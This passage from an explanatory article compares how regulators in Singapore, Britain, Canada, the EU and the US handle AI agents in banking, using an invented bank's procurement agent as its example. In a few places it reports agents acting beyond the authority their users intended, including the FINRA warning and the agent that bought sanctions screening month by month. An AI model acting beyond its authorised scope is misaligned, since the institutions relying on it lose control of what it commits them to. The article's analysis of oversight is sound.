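An institution would keep an inventory of its AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, according to Fintech News Singapore. The inventory may be hard to keep complete because vendors add AI to products that banks already have. If an update to a bank's purchasing software added an agent, there would be no separate purchase to alert the bank, and the bank would list the agent only if someone read the release notes.

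The sanctions purchase would rate high on impact, because an error could let illegal payments through. Its complexity is at least moderate, since the agent reads long documents and chooses its own steps. If the chief operating officer sees only the agent's summary, the bank should not rate its reliance on the agent as low just because the officer makes the decision. Before choosing a rating, the bank should check how often approvers open the source documents and how often they overturn the agent's choice.

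The rating affects which safeguards a bank needs. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes a draft in which the need for explanations depends on how far the institution relies on AI for the final decision, and high-risk uses need contingency plans. A bank that underestimated its reliance would therefore accept weaker explanations from the agent when its executives had no other basis for the decision.

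The draft's controls included human oversight. MAS favours principles over detailed rules, so a bank still has to decide whether an executive's signature is enough or whether a specialist must read B's certificate first. A Singaporean bank could keep its signature-only process and call it human oversight, and its supervisor would then have to judge whether the oversight was real.

Financial institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The invented bank would therefore be accountable for both the rented agent that chose B and any AI that B uses to dismiss possible sanctions matches. The bank should probably do its own tests of B's AI instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

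Banks can start from a handbook with case studies that MAS published in March 2026. Twenty-four banks, insurers and other firms helped write it under an industry programme called Project MindForge. SAFR, the checkpoint design, covers individual actions by agents.

Tan reports that MAS intends to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. Breaching MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but MAS can consider an institution's compliance when assessing how risky the institution is.

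### Britain and Canada

In Britain, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out five principles for managing model risk. It took effect in May 2024, and the PRA amended it in April 2026. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

The PRA's 2023 definition of a model is much wider than the American one. The output can be qualitative, so a recommendation to choose B could count even without a score. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying some of the same controls to fixed-rule methods that strongly affect business decisions. A bank supervised by the PRA might therefore have reason to test the rule that compares B's expiry date with 30 June, which the American agencies exclude. The PRA's definition doesn't mention agents, but a bank would have trouble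 arguing that it excludes an agent that scores suppliers.

SS1/23 may also not apply to the invented bank because it covers banks that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models, and many smaller banks use standard formulas instead. A large bank would enter the agent in its model inventory, assign it to a tier based on its importance and complexity, and have independent staff validate it. If the agent is a vendor's product, the PRA expects the bank to validate its own use and monitor the results, so the vendor's certificate of quality wouldn't be enough. A senior manager is responsible for the whole framework, as under the Senior Managers Regime.

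Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, with no equivalent of Britain's condition about capital models. OSFI's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods and requires only that the model process data to generate results. Those results include B's score, its rank and the recommendation to choose it.

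OSFI expects banks to keep a model inventory and give each model a risk rating, and it lists autonomy among the factors that can affect the rating. Including autonomy suits agents better than rating them on complexity alone. If the bank let its agent send award letters without approval, the rating ought to rise even though the model would be no more complex.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these texts that is itself binding law. It covers AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy, so it covers agents. But its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and supplier selection isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

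The Act's third annex contains that list. The entries that matter most to banks are evaluating people's creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and recruiting or managing workers. An agent that compares four software firms does none of these. It does examine B's finances, but the credit entry covers natural persons, and B is a company.

A few purchases are less clearly outside the high-risk category. The entry on employment also mentions access to self-employment and covers systems that select people, so an agent that ranks freelance programmers might be high-risk, even though the bank treats the work as a purchase of services. The same could be true of an agent that rates the personal credit of a sole trader who has submitted a bid. If the bank also used its purchasing agent to sort job applications, the agent would become high-risk.

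The EU's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply in August 2026 to the uses listed in the third annex of the AI Act. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

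When the duties apply, a bank using a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. These steps would be sensible for the sanctions purchase too, although the AI Act doesn't require them there. DORA already makes the bank responsible for checking B, so an EU bank can't treat the missing entry as permission to let the agent choose unsupervised.

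### Warnings from FINRA and the Financial Stability Board

FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, covered AI agents in its annual oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act beyond the authority their user intended or without a person validating their actions, and that long chains of steps can make their results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should take part, how to track what an agent does and how to restrict its behaviour.

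FINRA doesn't supervise banks, but it does supervise the brokers that many banking groups own. Its warning about authority applies to the agent that bought sanctions screening one month at a time. FINRA's report creates no new obligations, but it publicly described the main hazards of agents four months before the banking agencies called the technology too new for their guidance.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has also called for tighter controls. It says autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed", according to *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Business Times, 2026). This concern about speed applies more to trading and payments than to procurement, where decisions can usually wait.

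### The texts compared

| Text | Covers agents? | Binding? | Applies | Approval | Records | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | No | No | Since April 2026, mainly to banks above $30 billion | Validation, usually before first use | Inventory and documentation | Bank validates and monitors vendors' models |
| Singapore: MAS Guidelines | Yes, by name | No, but MAS can weigh compliance | October 2027 and October 2028 | Board oversight; human oversight among the draft's controls | AI inventory in the draft | Bank accountable for third parties' AI |
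| UK: SS1/23 | Not by name, but the 2023 definition is wide enough | No, an expectation | Since May 2024, to banks with approved capital models | Independent validation | Model inventory | Bank validates its own use |
| Canada: E-23 | Not by name, but includes AI | No, an expectation | May 2027 | Review and approval of the model | Inventory and documentation | Same principles for vendors' models |
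| EU: AI Act | Yes, but choosing a supplier isn't high-risk | Yes | High-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Logs of high-risk systems | Separate duties for provider and user |
| US brokers: FINRA's report | Yes, by name | No new duties | Published December 2025 | Suggests deciding where a person takes part | Suggests tracking agents' actions | Existing rules also apply to vendors' tools |

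The approval column could mislead a bank, because approval in the American, British and Canadian texts mostly means that the bank approves a model before using it. None of the six texts requires a named person to approve each supplier that an agent recommends. A bank could validate its agent, list it in an inventory and assign it an owner, all to a supervisor's satisfaction, and still sign with B. Validation would help only if the testers had included scanned certificates and counted the misread dates.

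### Whether leaving agents out helps American banks

The best argument for the American exclusion is that detailed guidance would soon be out of date. The 2011 text lasted 15 years, but new releases of the model that Han tested came about every two months. A full validation that took three months would be out of date before it was finished. Banks might stay on an old model to avoid the paperwork, even if the new one misread fewer certificates.

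Bringing agents under a definition written for models that predict borrower default could also lead validation teams to do the wrong work. A team would want to document the theory behind the agent's scores, even though no such theory exists. It might spend months describing the language model and never test whether the agent reads dates correctly. Without that definition to follow, a sensible bank can start with the errors that would hurt it most.

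Some people in the industry think the existing arrangements already do much of what is needed. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to ensure these systems operate safely. This is true at least of the worst cases. If B's software let illegal payments through, a supervisor could act against the bank without a guideline on agents.

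The case against the exclusion is that banks need to know what good practice is before something goes wrong. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical but insists that banks still have to face the risks. A careful bank will read the footnote that way, but a less careful one may stop at "not within the scope" and conclude that its agent needs no validation.

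The uncertainty is also greater for small banks. Examiners' questions are private, so a large bank learns what interests them from their constant visits, while a small bank has to guess or pay a consultant to guess. A small bank also has less to point to when a vendor refuses to provide test results. If supervisors published their expectations, it could at least tell the vendor that every other customer will want the same results.

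Criticism from examiners could partly make up for the lack of guidance, since a bank that hears in March that its approvers never open source documents can change the process by April. But federal regulators have recently raised the bar for issuing such criticism. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to scrap those policies because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Issuing no guidance on agents and limiting criticism might each be defensible alone, but together they leave a bank with no instructions beforehand and fewer warnings afterwards. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

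The argument about speed is convincing for testing methods but much less so for the basics. A bank should know which agents it has, who is responsible for each, what each may commit the bank to, and whether the vendor will warn it before changing the model. These basics don't depend on which model is newest, and the agencies could have set them out on a single page. MAS has shown that a supervisor can issue general expectations now and leave the details about agents for later.

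Waiting for guidance would be a poor strategy for an American bank in any case. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its draft in November 2025 and will expect full compliance in October 2028, almost three years later. The American agencies don't have a draft. If they started one now and took as long as MAS, the bank's three-year contract with B could end before the guidance applied.
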